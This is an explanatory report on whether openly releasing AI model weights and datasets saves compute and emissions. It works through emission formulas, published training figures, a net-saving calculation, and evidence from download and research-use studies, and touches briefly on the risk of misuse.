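# Open release of AI models and datasets: savings in compute and emissions, and the risk of misuse

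## What is released, and how the emissions of a training run are counted

Open release means publishing a trained AI model, or the materials used to make it, so that other people can download and use them. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek release models this way, and so do academic groups. Most of the files are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models, according to *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026).

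Developers often give an environmental reason for a release. In *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on one of its early open models, Meta argued below a table of emissions that others would not need to repeat the training because the model is public. But the released files also reach people who want them for fraud or malware, and a developer cannot recall a file once others have copied it.

The savings and the risk of misuse both depend on what people would have done had the developer released nothing. A download saves the electricity of a training run if it replaces one, but it saves no training if the user would otherwise have used a commercial chatbot. A criminal who already has an equally good model gains little from a new one.

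### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), using 2,048 graphics processors, or GPUs, for a little under two months. This first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet answer questions well.

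Fine-tuning turns the base model into one people can talk to. For Llama 2, Meta collected 27,540 example prompts and answers and trained the model to imitate the answers. Human raters then compared pairs of answers and marked the better one. Meta trained a second model to predict their choices, and trained the chat model further towards answers the second model scored highly. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes electricity with every query and can use more than training over the life of a popular model.

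Pretraining, the first stage, uses nearly all of the compute in a training run. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for fine-tuning, so pretraining took about 96% of the total. (The fine-tuning figure is a slight understatement, because DeepSeek used a separate reasoning model at that stage and did not count the compute used to train it.) Anyone who starts from a published base model therefore avoids most of the compute.

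### What a developer can publish

The weights matter most, because whoever has them can run and alter the model. A developer may also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training or at its end. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a multilingual model, on a French public supercomputer and saved a checkpoint every three hours in case the hardware failed. Outsiders can use published checkpoints to study how a model learns or to resume training partway through.

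A release can also include the training data, the code and the tools for testing a model. The code may be only a few files that load and run the weights, or it may be the full training code. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a fairly broad release, with weights, source code, an evaluation library and documentation for each published checkpoint, though the licence forbids thirteen kinds of use.

An open-weight model is one whose weights are public, whatever else its developer withholds. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, is an example. According to the European Open Source AI Index, its repository includes code for running the model but not for training it, and the weights are under Meta's own licence. A fully open model comes with weights, training data and code, and usually intermediate checkpoints as well. *LLM360 K2* (2025) documents one with 65 billion weights. The difference matters for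 claims about saved computation, because users of either model can build on the result of its pretraining, but K2's users can also inspect and reuse the steps that produced it.

Hosted models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, stay on the provider's servers, and users reach them through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can refuse a request or close an account, but it has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer. Hosted access also spares users a training run, so any estimate of savings has to compare open release with a world where people can already pay per query to use a hosted model.

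### From GPU-hours to tonnes

Few developers meter the electricity of a training run and publish the reading. The usual practice is to calculate it, with two formulas that Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set out in much this form:

Energy (kWh) = GPU-hours × average power per GPU (watts) × data-centre overhead ÷ 1,000

Emissions (tCO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity of the grid (kg CO2e per kWh) ÷ 1,000

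Emissions are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2e), which count methane and other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Data-centre overhead is measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity entering the building divided by the electricity reaching the computers. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other losses add 50% to the electricity the computers use. Patterson and colleagues give a US average of 1.59 for 2020 and 1.11 for a Google data centre in Iowa. Carbon intensity, the emissions from generating one kilowatt-hour of electricity, varies more than anything else in the calculation, from about 0.06 kg on the largely nuclear French grid to above 0.6 kg where most electricity comes from coal.

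Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the formulas to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek published the GPU-hours, 2.79 million after rounding, but not the power draw. Its H800 chips have a rated maximum of 700 watts, and Raza and colleagues assume that they averaged half of that, 350 watts. For overhead they take 1.1, a typical value for a very large modern data centre:

2,790,000 × 350 × 1.1 ÷ 1,000 = 1,074,150 kWh, or about 1.07 GWh

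At China's average carbon intensity of 0.51 kg per kWh:

1,074,150 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 548 tCO2e

Only the GPU-hours in this calculation come from DeepSeek. Raza and colleagues also vary the other three inputs:

| Scenario | Power, as share of rated maximum | Overhead | Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | Result (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 1.1 | 0.35 | 301 |
| Middle | 50% | 1.1 | 0.51 | 548 |
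| High | 70% | 1.2 | 0.60 | 984 |

The middle estimate probably assumes too little power per chip. Raza and colleagues justify the 50% by the design of DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. But that design saves energy mainly by shortening the run, which the GPU-hours already reflect. The power a chip draws while working is a separate matter, and DeepSeek made an effort to keep its chips busy. The K2 team observed a steady 340 watts on chips rated at 400, or 85%. At 85%, with everything else unchanged, the DeepSeek-V3 figure rises to about 930 tonnes.

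The emissions could also be much lower, depending on where the model was trained. The same 1.07 GWh would produce about 61 tonnes on the French grid that powered BLOOM. Raza and colleagues note that some Chinese regions run largely on hydropower, so the figure could be well below their low scenario.

Many developers do not even publish GPU-hours. For these models, Wang and colleagues divide the number of arithmetic operations in training by the chip's speed to get the time, then multiply by the chip's power to get the energy used. They adjust both time and power for chips that work below full capacity. A chip at half capacity takes twice as long, and they assume it draws half the power. The two adjustments cancel, so the method gives the same emissions for an inefficient run as for an efficient one.

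A training run can use more electricity than the rated power of its chips suggests. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, measured the power draw of the cluster that trained BLOOM at 200 kilowatts during training. Keeping the servers switched on took 64 kilowatts, the network, cooling and other infrastructure took 27, and the training itself took the remaining 109. Over the 118 days of the run, the total comes to roughly 570 MWh, compared with 433 MWh calculated from the rated power of the chips alone. Multiplying the lower figure by an overhead of 1.1 would have closed only about a third of the gap.

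### Published figures for scale

The figures below cover only the final training runs of models from 2022 to 2024, not the experiments that came before each run. They are given before any deduction for purchases of clean electricity.

| Model | Year | GPU-hours | Training emissions (tCO2e) | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 1.08 million | 24.7–50.5 | Disclosed | Luccioni and colleagues |
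| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 1.72 million | 291 | Disclosed | *Llama 2* |
| GPT-4 (hosted) | 2023 | Not disclosed | 4,240–18,870 | Estimated | Raza and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2.79 million | 548 (301–984) | Estimated | Raza and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 30.84 million | 8,930 | Disclosed | Meta |

"Disclosed" means that the developer or project team published the number. In every such row, the team calculated it from the rated power of the chips, so it is still an estimate, though a better-informed one.

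Some more recent open models need no more GPU-hours than these. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 6 million for Apertus-70B. Both used newer chips, so the hours are not strictly comparable.

The rows are also hard to compare with one another. Llama 3.1 405B appears to have emitted sixteen times as much as DeepSeek-V3, but it used only eleven times the GPU-hours, on chips with the same 700-watt rating. Most of the remaining difference arises because Meta assumed the chips drew their full rated power, while Raza and colleagues assumed half.

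Published estimates of the emissions from BLOOM's training run differ by a factor of about nine because their methods differ. Luccioni and colleagues estimate 24.7 tonnes for the electricity the chips used, and 50.5 tonnes when they include idle power and hardware manufacturing. The BLOOM team's model paper, with a larger allowance for idle equipment, gives 81 tonnes. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the first Llama models, gives 27 tonnes for the grid BLOOM was trained on and 183 for the average US grid, which Meta used to compare models as if they had been trained in the same data centre. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which fills gaps in disclosure with assumptions, gives 220 tonnes because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix.

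Meta's total of 539 tonnes for Llama 2 covers a family of four models, but Raza and colleagues list it against the 70-billion-weight model, which accounts for 291 tonnes. Another 154 tonnes, more than a quarter of the total, came from a 34-billion-weight model that Meta trained but did not release with the others. Meta's remark that nobody else need bear these costs appears beneath the full total, even though outsiders could not download that model.

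### Location-based and market-based accounting

Location-based accounting multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions per kilowatt-hour of the grid that supplies it. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, for instance through renewable-energy certificates. A company with enough renewable contracts can therefore report zero emissions from electricity even if its servers run on a grid that burns gas and coal.

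The rules come from the GHG Protocol, a partnership of businesses, campaign groups and governments that sets the common standard for reporting corporate emissions. The law firm Philip Lee explains in *An overview of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol Scope 2 Guidance Consultation* (2025) that companies in markets where such contracts exist must report both figures. The rules are being revised.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card reports both location-based and market-based emissions. For the 405-billion-weight model, it gives 8,930 tonnes by location and 0 by market, on the grounds that Meta matches all of its electricity use with renewable energy. The Llama 2 paper instead stated that Meta's sustainability programme had "directly offset" all 539 tonnes. Neither statement means that the training run used no electricity from fossil fuels.

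In the figures that Patterson and colleagues report, Google uses a stricter version of the deduction, subtracting only clean electricity that it bought on the same local grid for the same hour. In Iowa this lowered the intensity from 0.478 to 0.080 kg per kWh.

Outsiders cannot easily check Meta's location-based figure because the model card gives neither the overhead nor the grid. Dividing the figure by the GPU-hours times the rated power gives about 0.41 kg per kWh with overhead included, which is plausible for the United States. A Hugging Face user, mrchrisadams, followed the card's methodology link and found a paper that appeared to be about Google (*What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*).

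The location-based figure is the right one for estimating the emissions a release saves. The Llama 3.1 card reports zero market-based emissions from training, then states that others will not incur the training emissions because the model has been released. If training really emitted nothing, a second company with the same kind of contracts would also have emitted nothing by repeating it, and the release would have saved no emissions in that case. The claimed saving makes sense only if the 8,930 tonnes in the location-based figure are counted as real emissions.

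## The argument that a shared checkpoint saves a training run

The 8,930 tonnes of emissions that Meta reports for Llama 3.1 405B count as a saving only if somebody else would otherwise have repeated the training. Hugging Face, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, have all argued that releasing a model spares others the run. They usually make the argument in a sentence or two, and never with a count of the runs that a release prevented.

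### From a hope to a flat statement

Programmers are most likely to meet the claim in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a software library that downloads, runs and trains models. On the front page for version 4.19.4, the company wrote that pretrained models "can reduce your compute costs, carbon footprint" and save the time of training a model from scratch. It kept the sentence almost unchanged in version 4.44.2, and gave no figure or source in either version. In March 2026 the library's description on GitHub, Hugging Face's *Transformers*, still listed a smaller carbon footprint among the reasons to use the library. By December 2026 the company had dropped the sentence from the documentation's front page.

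The documentation is written for someone choosing between downloading a model and training one. For that person, the claim that a shared checkpoint saves a training run is true almost by definition, because fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the compute of pretraining. This does not show that a release lowers emissions overall, because many of the people who download a model would never have trained one.

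Researchers have made this broader claim in papers that accompany their models. *MERLOT RESERVE* (Zellers, Lu and colleagues, 2022) makes it most cautiously. Training its model on the images, sound and subtitles of 20 million YouTube videos emitted 8.23 tonnes. The paper says it is "possible" that the model could save energy overall once other researchers build on it. As evidence, it reports that the smaller version of the model uses less energy than its predecessor, which was already more efficient than older systems. That saving comes from using a more efficient model, and it would arise even if nobody avoided a pretraining run.

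A few months later Meta released OPT, a family of language models with up to 175 billion weights. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) warned that repeated attempts to replicate a model of that size would add to the field's growing use of compute. One of their two reasons for giving researchers the weights was to reduce the environmental impact of research at this scale. They estimated emissions of 75 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for the largest model, and roughly twice that once they included smaller comparison models, experiments and downtime.

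When Meta released its first Llama models in 2023, it hoped the release would reduce future emissions, "since the training is already done". It added that some of the models were small enough to run on a single GPU, but that concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Meta put the whole project's emissions at 1,015 tonnes. The final training runs of the four models account for only about 300 tonnes of that, and most of the rest presumably came from experiments.

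*Llama 2*, published later the same year, replaced the hope with a flat statement that other companies would be spared the costs, "saving more global resources". The paper gives no evidence for the stronger wording. Meta calculated its own emissions and assumed that other companies would otherwise have emitted as much.

In *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) introduced OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute whose larger version has 7 billion weights. They write in an appendix that they hope the release can reduce future emissions by letting others skip pretraining. In their ethics statement they write, without hedging, that practitioners can build on OLMo instead of training their own model, because doing so would repeat the work and add to its environmental impact.

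Groeneveld and colleagues estimated their training run's emissions at about 70 tonnes. They sampled one server's power draw every 25 milliseconds, averaged it over the run and multiplied by the number of servers. They did not estimate what other people would have emitted without OLMo. They also say their figure leaves out, among other things, rebound effects, the extra computing that people do because it has become cheaper.

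Sasha Luccioni, the lead author of the study of BLOOM's emissions, has made this argument on behalf of Hugging Face. In an interview for AlgorithmWatch's *Community Building* (2023), she called fine-tuning a shared model "definitely more environmentally friendly" than creating one from scratch. She wrote in Hugging Face's *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2025) that reusing models instead of training new ones can save many tonnes of CO2, and cited estimates of 25 to 500 tonnes for training a large model.

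That range covers the emissions from one training run. Calculating the total saving also requires the number of runs avoided, and download counts cannot be used in its place. Luccioni points out in the same article that many of the most downloaded models are small, such as BERT-base, with 110 million weights, and MobileNet-v3, with 2.55 million. Training a model of that size emits far less than 25 tonnes, so multiplying downloads by her range would greatly overstate the saving.

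### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Training a model from scratch causes substantial emissions.
2. Adapting a released model causes much lower emissions than training a comparable one.
3. Without the release, some of its users would have trained a model of their own.
4. The release does not bring about so much extra training and use that the saving disappears.

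If all four hold, the release lowers total emissions.

Published figures for the emissions of large training runs range from tens to thousands of tonnes, and there is little reason to dispute them. It is also fairly certain that adapting a model takes little compute. Fine-tuning took only about 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours, and many users need much less because they use a technique called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It is harder to establish how much extra activity a release causes, and this matters only if the release avoided some training.

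The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that users would otherwise have trained their own model. Meta gives a reason to doubt this in the introduction to *Llama 2*, where it observes that high computational requirements have limited the development of large language models to a few players. If that is right, most of the people who downloaded Llama 2 could not have trained anything like it, so their downloads avoided no pretraining. Any savings would then depend on whether the few players who could have trained a similar model had planned to.

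Training was already out of reach for many researchers when models were much smaller. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, noted that nobody could reproduce the best results of BERT-large, a Google model with about 350 million weights, on a single GPU. Grover, a 1.5-billion-weight model from their own institute, had taken two weeks on 256 of Google's TPU chips, at an estimated cost of $25,000. Facebook's RoBERTa had needed around 25,000 GPU-hours. Llama 3.1 405B took more than 1,200 times as many GPU-hours as RoBERTa, on faster chips.

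A release with a million users could still save a lot of compute if ten of them each cancelled a large training run. But to support the claim that a release saved compute, the developer has to give some information about those ten users, because the number of people who found the model useful is not enough.

### What users would otherwise have done

Someone unable to download a particular model could have trained a model, used hosted access, used an older or smaller model, or done without.

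Only the first of these involves a training run that the release could prevent. That run would often be smaller than the developer's, because a company that needs a model to sort customer complaints has no reason to replicate one with 405 billion weights. But anyone training from scratch also has to experiment. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the computation needed to produce a result is proportional to the computation needed to process one example, times the size of the dataset, times the number of experiments. A user who starts from a finished model avoids many of those experiments too. If the user would have experimented on the scale that Meta did for OPT or the first Llama models, the saving would be two to three times the emissions of the final run.

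Anyone who mainly wants a working chatbot can use a hosted service instead. Meta said that earlier open models could not replace closed products like ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and presented the chat version of Llama 2 as a possible substitute. A company that switches from ChatGPT to Llama 2 only moves its queries to different computers, which may use more or less electricity than OpenAI's.

Older and smaller models are a realistic fallback whenever several open models perform about equally well. OLMo was such a case. Groeneveld and colleagues compared its 7-billion-weight version with other open models of similar size on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge:

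| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 70.3 |
| MPT-7B | 69.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 69.6 |
| OLMo-7B | 69.3 |

Anyone who only wanted a base model of that size to fine-tune already had at least four to choose from. But for researchers who needed OLMo's training data, code or more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, Llama 2 would have been a poor replacement.

Groeneveld and colleagues use this point when they discuss misuse. They argue that a stricter licence for OLMo would not have removed the overall risk, because developers had already released a number of comparable models under permissive licences. That is reasonable, but it also applies to the environmental benefit. Most of the practitioners whom the ethics statement credits with avoiding a training run could have used Llama 2 instead, just as a would-be abuser could have. Zellers and colleagues are more consistent.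 They compare their model with training from scratch for both the environmental benefit and the risk of misuse, and accept that it might help someone who wants to generate fake content more than training their own model would.

Some users of a shared checkpoint would not have trained their own model if it had been unavailable. Luccioni writes that many people in the field call themselves "GPU poor", meaning they lack ready access to large amounts of computing power. A student in this position who downloads and fine-tunes a model may benefit greatly, but emissions rise slightly because the student would otherwise have done no computing. Broad access and lower emissions are both common reasons for open release, but they conflict here because the more a release helps people who could never have trained a model, the smaller the share of its users who avoided a training run.

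### Hosted access also spares its users a training run

Everyone who uses GPT-4 through ChatGPT or the API shares the same training run, so Meta's claim about Llama 2 would be just as true of a closed model. If the alternative is that every user trains a separate model, OpenAI can claim an enormous saving without releasing any weights.

The savings specific to open release come from people whose needs a hosted model cannot meet. A researcher may want to examine the model's internal workings, or a hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside company. Others need a model that works offline, or one that the provider cannot change or withdraw. Fine-tuning is less clear-cut, because some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models.

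OPT shows that such needs can lead to a training run. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's paid API for GPT-3 in their own tests, but they still trained a model of the same size, on 992 GPUs. They did so because only a few well-funded laboratories had access to the full weights of such models, which held back research into how and why the models work. Meta might well have skipped the run if OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-3. This makes OPT a strong example of a run that an open release could have prevented, though not a certain one, because Meta also wanted to document the whole training process and apply newer methods.

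The case also shows that the terms of a release affect whether it saves a training run. Meta published the OPT models with up to 66 billion weights, but gave the largest, OPT-175B, only to researchers who requested it, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A company that wanted a model of that size for a product would have needed a different one. A release also prevents only those runs whose models it can adequately replace. BLOOM, which was already in development when the OPT paper came out, has about as many weights as OPT-175B, but its developers wanted it to cover many languages, and the OPT models learned mostly from English text.

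So the relevant group is quite narrow. It consists of people and organisations that need the weights, can afford to train a model, and would not have settled for an existing open model.

### Calculating the net saving

The four options can be combined in one formula. Call anyone who builds on the released model an adopter. Then:

Net saving = Σ (pᵢ × Rᵢ) − A − I

The sum runs over all adopters. For each adopter i, pᵢ is the probability that they would otherwise have trained a model, and Rᵢ is the emissions from that training run. A is the total emissions from all adopters adapting the released model. I is the emissions from induced activity, meaning other computing that happens only because of the release, such as additional models and queries. Adopters who would have used hosted access, chosen another model or done without have a pᵢ of zero, so they add nothing to the first term but can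 still add to A and I.

As an example, take Olmo 3 32B, a later fully open model from the Allen Institute, whose final run emitted 503 tonnes. Suppose that 100 adopters each emit 1 tonne in fine-tuning it, and that each would otherwise have carried out a run of the same size with probability p. The 1 tonne is an assumption, but a sensible one for a serious project: DeepSeek's 5,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning come to almost exactly 1 tonne with Raza and colleagues' middle values. Leaving out induced activity for now:

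Net saving = 100 × p × 503 − 100 × 1

The net saving is zero when p is 1 ÷ 503, or about 0.2%. When p is 2%, the net saving is 1,006 − 100 = 906 tonnes.

A break-even point of 0.2% looks easy to reach, and it is the best argument for the claim. One avoided run offsets the emissions from about 500 adopters' fine-tuning. But a release can only avoid a whole number of runs. With 100 adopters, each with a 0.2% chance of avoiding a run, the expected number of avoided runs is 0.2, and if the adopters decide independently, there is an 82% chance that the release avoids none. Even at 2%, there is a 13% chance that it avoids none, in which case it has added 100 tonnes of emissions.

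Real adopters will not all have the same probability of training their own model either. An average of 2% could easily mean that, out of 100 adopters, two would certainly have trained one and the rest never would have. The 906 tonnes then depend entirely on those two, and a survey of typical users would probably miss them.

The result also depends on the size of the run the adopter would have done. The next table keeps the 100 adopters and the 1 tonne of fine-tuning, but replaces the 503 tonnes with the emissions of two smaller runs that Groeneveld and colleagues list.

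| Run avoided | Emissions (tCO2e) | Break-even probability | Net saving at 2% (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 503 | 0.2% | 906 |
| OLMo-7B, trained in Australia | 70 | 1.4% | 40 |
| LLaMA 7B | 14 | 7.1% | −72 |

If the adopters would have trained something like the smallest Llama model, a 2% chance is no longer enough to prevent the release from increasing emissions. Counting the experiments that an adopter would have run lowers the break-even probability. If those experiments triple the emissions per avoided run, the probability in the last row falls from 7.1% to 2.4%.

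The emissions saved also depend on where the adopter would have trained. The Allen Institute trained OLMo-7B twice, once in Australia and once on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs on hydropower. The Australian run accounts for all of the 70 tonnes, because Groeneveld and colleagues count the electricity at LUMI as carbon-free. (With another published estimate for hydropower, the LUMI run would come to about 3.5 tonnes.) An adopter who would have trained on such a grid saves hardly any emissions by skipping the run. The break-even probability stays the same if the adopter would use the same grid for fine-tuning, because cleaner electricity shrinks both terms by the same proportion.

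The formula slightly understates the emissions saved by open release in one respect. It subtracts all the emissions of adaptation, although some adopters would have fine-tuned a different model anyway. For them, it should subtract only the difference in emissions between the two fine-tuning runs, rather than the full 1 tonne.

A larger correction may be necessary on the other side, because the formula assumes the developer would have trained the model with or without the release. That may be true of a company that also wants the model for its own products, but the Allen Institute built OLMo to publish it and might not have built it otherwise. If the same is true of Olmo 3 32B, the 503 tonnes from its training run count as induced activity. The break-even probability then rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, and the net saving at a probability of 2% falls from 906 to 403 tonnes.

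That leaves the induced activity of the adopters and of everyone who uses their models. In the example with p at 2%, this activity would cancel the whole saving if it came to about 9 tonnes per adopter, or about 4 tonnes if the developer's run is also counted.

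## Evidence on how many training runs were avoided

Avoided training runs usually leave no public record, so researchers have studied what they can observe: the emissions of trained models, how people use published weights, and the links between models and their derivatives. The coding company Cursor has also disclosed what share of the compute behind its products went into the open model they are built on. These sources give a fair idea of how much an avoided run saves, but they are much weaker evidence of how often adopters would otherwise have trained a model.

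### Emissions from the models that people did train

In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang and colleagues estimated the training emissions of the most popular models on Hugging Face up to August 2025. They started from 6,638 repositories with at least 5,000 downloads and removed duplicates, which left 5,227 models. They also dropped quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory, because making one involves no new training run. Their total is about 60,000 ± 24,000 tCO2e, and Llama 3.1 405B accounts for about a seventh of it.

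Most developers disclose too little for a direct calculation, so Wang and colleagues sorted the models into three tiers:

| Tier | What the developer disclosed | Repositories, including duplicates | Share of emissions | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emissions, energy, or details of the hardware and running time | 742 | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | Enough to work out the number of operations, but not the hardware or running time | 2,623 | 60% | 55% |
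| 3 | The number of weights at most | 3,273 | 7% | 120% |

For Tier 2 they fitted a formula to better-documented models, which predicts emissions from the number of operations, the type of chip and the grid. For Tier 3 they used a similar formula based on the number of weights, or the average for comparable models if even that number was missing. Nearly half the repositories are in Tier 3, but they contribute so little that the worst-documented models hardly affect the total. The overall margin of error is an average of the three expected errors, weighted by share of emissions. (That average is closer to 45% than to the 40% they report.)

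Wang and colleagues checked their method against 292 models whose developers had disclosed emissions. After they excluded the most extreme errors, the median error was 32%. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed value, and 82% were within a factor of three. They estimated 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with the 8,930 that Meta reports. Their estimate for Llama 3 70B was less accurate, at 1,010 tonnes compared with Meta's 1,900. Meta's figures are themselves estimates, so agreement with them shows that the method reproduces a developer's calculations but doesn't test it against metered electricity use.

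About 56,000 of the 60,000 tonnes came from foundation and standalone models, which averaged 12 tonnes each, implying roughly 4,700 models. The other 4,000 or so came from fine-tuned models, which averaged 8 tonnes each, implying roughly 500.

These figures all measure emissions that developers produced. Estimating the emissions avoided requires an assumption about what the developers of the 500 fine-tuned models would have done without a base model, which the data don't show. If none of them would have trained their own, reuse avoided nothing and the fine-tuning added 4,000 tonnes. If each would have trained a model with average emissions of 12 tonnes, reuse avoided 6,000 tonnes, for a net saving of 2,000. If just one would have repeated the training of Llama 3.1 405B, that run alone would have emitted more than twice as much as all the fine-tuning.

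The average of 8 tonnes may also be too high for ordinary fine-tuning. When only a model's size is known, the fitted formula assigns an instruction-tuned model about 37% of the emissions of a base model of the same size. However, the count leaves out failed runs, unpopular models and anything companies kept private, and avoided commercial runs would most likely be found among those private products.

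Annual emissions from these popular models rose from about 450 tonnes in 2020–2021 to more than 40,000 in 2024–2025, and the final year accounted for about two-thirds of the total. Developers were therefore training far more even as the number of free base models grew. Releases may still have saved training runs, since emissions might have risen even faster without them, but any savings were not enough to stop the growth.

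### What researchers need weights for

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, looked at which kinds of research need a model's weights. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and read up to 100 of the most cited papers that mention each family in the title or abstract. Out of 516 different papers, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. (The total is 258 if a paper counts once for each family it used.)

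They sorted these papers by what the researchers did with the model. Many papers fall into more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Use | Share of papers | Possible through hosted access? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% | To a very limited extent |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Modifying it in other ways, for example to handle longer texts | 16% | No |
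| Continued pretraining on a large new dataset | 8% | No |
| Combining it with another model | 8% | No |
| Testing how it runs on different hardware | 1% | No |

An eighth use is prompting, which means giving the model inputs and studying its outputs. Prompting works equally well on a hosted model, so Miller and colleagues left out papers that used models only in this way.

Customers can fine-tune a hosted model only within narrow limits. In June 2025 OpenAI accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, half its limit from earlier in the study. It offered three training methods and a handful of settings, and showed customers only a few measures of progress. Miller and colleagues judged that the work in most of the fine-tuning papers could not have been done this way, although some papers did not report how much data they used. Researchers who work with hosted models seem to do little besides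 prompting. All 129 papers in a comparison sample on GPT-4 and Claude 3 involved prompting, and Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a hosted model.

For most of these 242 papers, then, hosted access was not a realistic alternative. The researchers could still have used another open model or dropped the project, and many of them probably could not have trained a model. Universities contributed to 87% of the papers, and Miller and colleagues note that universities often lack the resources to build a base model. They also suggest that continued pretraining is rare because it needs more data and compute than many researchers have. A university group without the resources to continue a pretraining run is unlikely to have had enough to start one.

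Companies contributed to half of the papers, and some of those companies could certainly have trained a model. NVIDIA, for example, shrank a Mistral model from 12 to 8 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 from 8 to 4 billion, by removing weights and training the smaller model to imitate the larger one. Without the released models, it might have trained models of 8 and 4 billion weights from scratch, but it also trains larger models of its own and could have compressed one of those instead.

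Miller and colleagues selected papers whose research needed model weights, so the shares in the table apply to that research and not to everyone who downloads a model. The sample also favours well-cited papers and leaves out companies that publish nothing.

### Family trees and download counts

Developers who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can record which model they made it from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to draw family trees for the site's 1.86 million models. Some family lines span nearly 40 generations. They could compare the licences of parent and derivative for about 320,000 pairs.

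Counting each derivative as an avoided training run gives an implausibly large saving. Wang and colleagues put the emissions from training an average foundation or standalone model at 12 tonnes, so 320,000 avoided runs would have saved 3.8 million tonnes, more than 60 times their estimate for training every popular model on the site.

The number of derivatives is a misleading measure of how many training runs were avoided. Laufer and colleagues describe one family, IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's model, 13 are quantised copies. Someone who wants a smaller file of Granite would not otherwise have pretrained a language model, so these 13 avoided no training runs. The other five are fine-tuned models, and all the later generations descend from two of them. At most a few of the people who made these 146 derivatives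 are likely to have been planning a pretraining run.

Many derivatives also appear to have taken little effort. The documentation for about 30% of all derivatives includes a phrase such as "automatically generated", which standard fine-tuning software inserts. This is weak evidence about any single developer, since a well-funded team can also leave the default text in place.

Family trees can miss avoided runs too. Laufer and colleagues could use only the links that developers had recorded, and a company that builds a private product on an open model uploads nothing. The trees may therefore omit the cases that best support the climate argument.

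Download counts cover more users but in less detail. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs to analyse 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, but automatic downloads still distorted the figures. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small OPT model whenever its developers run certain tests. For some analyses, they therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

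Longpre and colleagues' results support Luccioni's point that many popular models are small. In 2025 the median downloaded model had 406 million weights, while a few very large models raised the mean to 20.8 billion. They also found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. People who download these versions mostly want to run a model on their own computer, and their alternative would have been a different model or a hosted service.

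### How much training a base model replaces

For adopters who would otherwise have trained their own model, the share of compute saved depends on how much further training they do. Someone who fine-tunes as lightly as DeepSeek did saves 99.8% by starting from a trained base model. Companies that build specialised products often train for much longer, so they save a smaller share.

Meta made the Code Llama programming models by training Llama 2 further on code. Wang and colleagues list Meta's figure of 65 tonnes for the emissions from this further training of the versions with 7, 13 and 34 billion weights. Training the three Llama 2 base models had emitted about 247 tonnes, so reusing them saved about 79% of the combined total. This saving did not depend on open release, because Meta reused its own weights, including those of the 34-billion-weight Llama 2 model, which it never published.

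Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI models. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software, without mentioning which model it had started from. Users soon found references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed the connection. As eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) has him saying a quarter of the pretraining, which would make the base's share of all compute smaller.)

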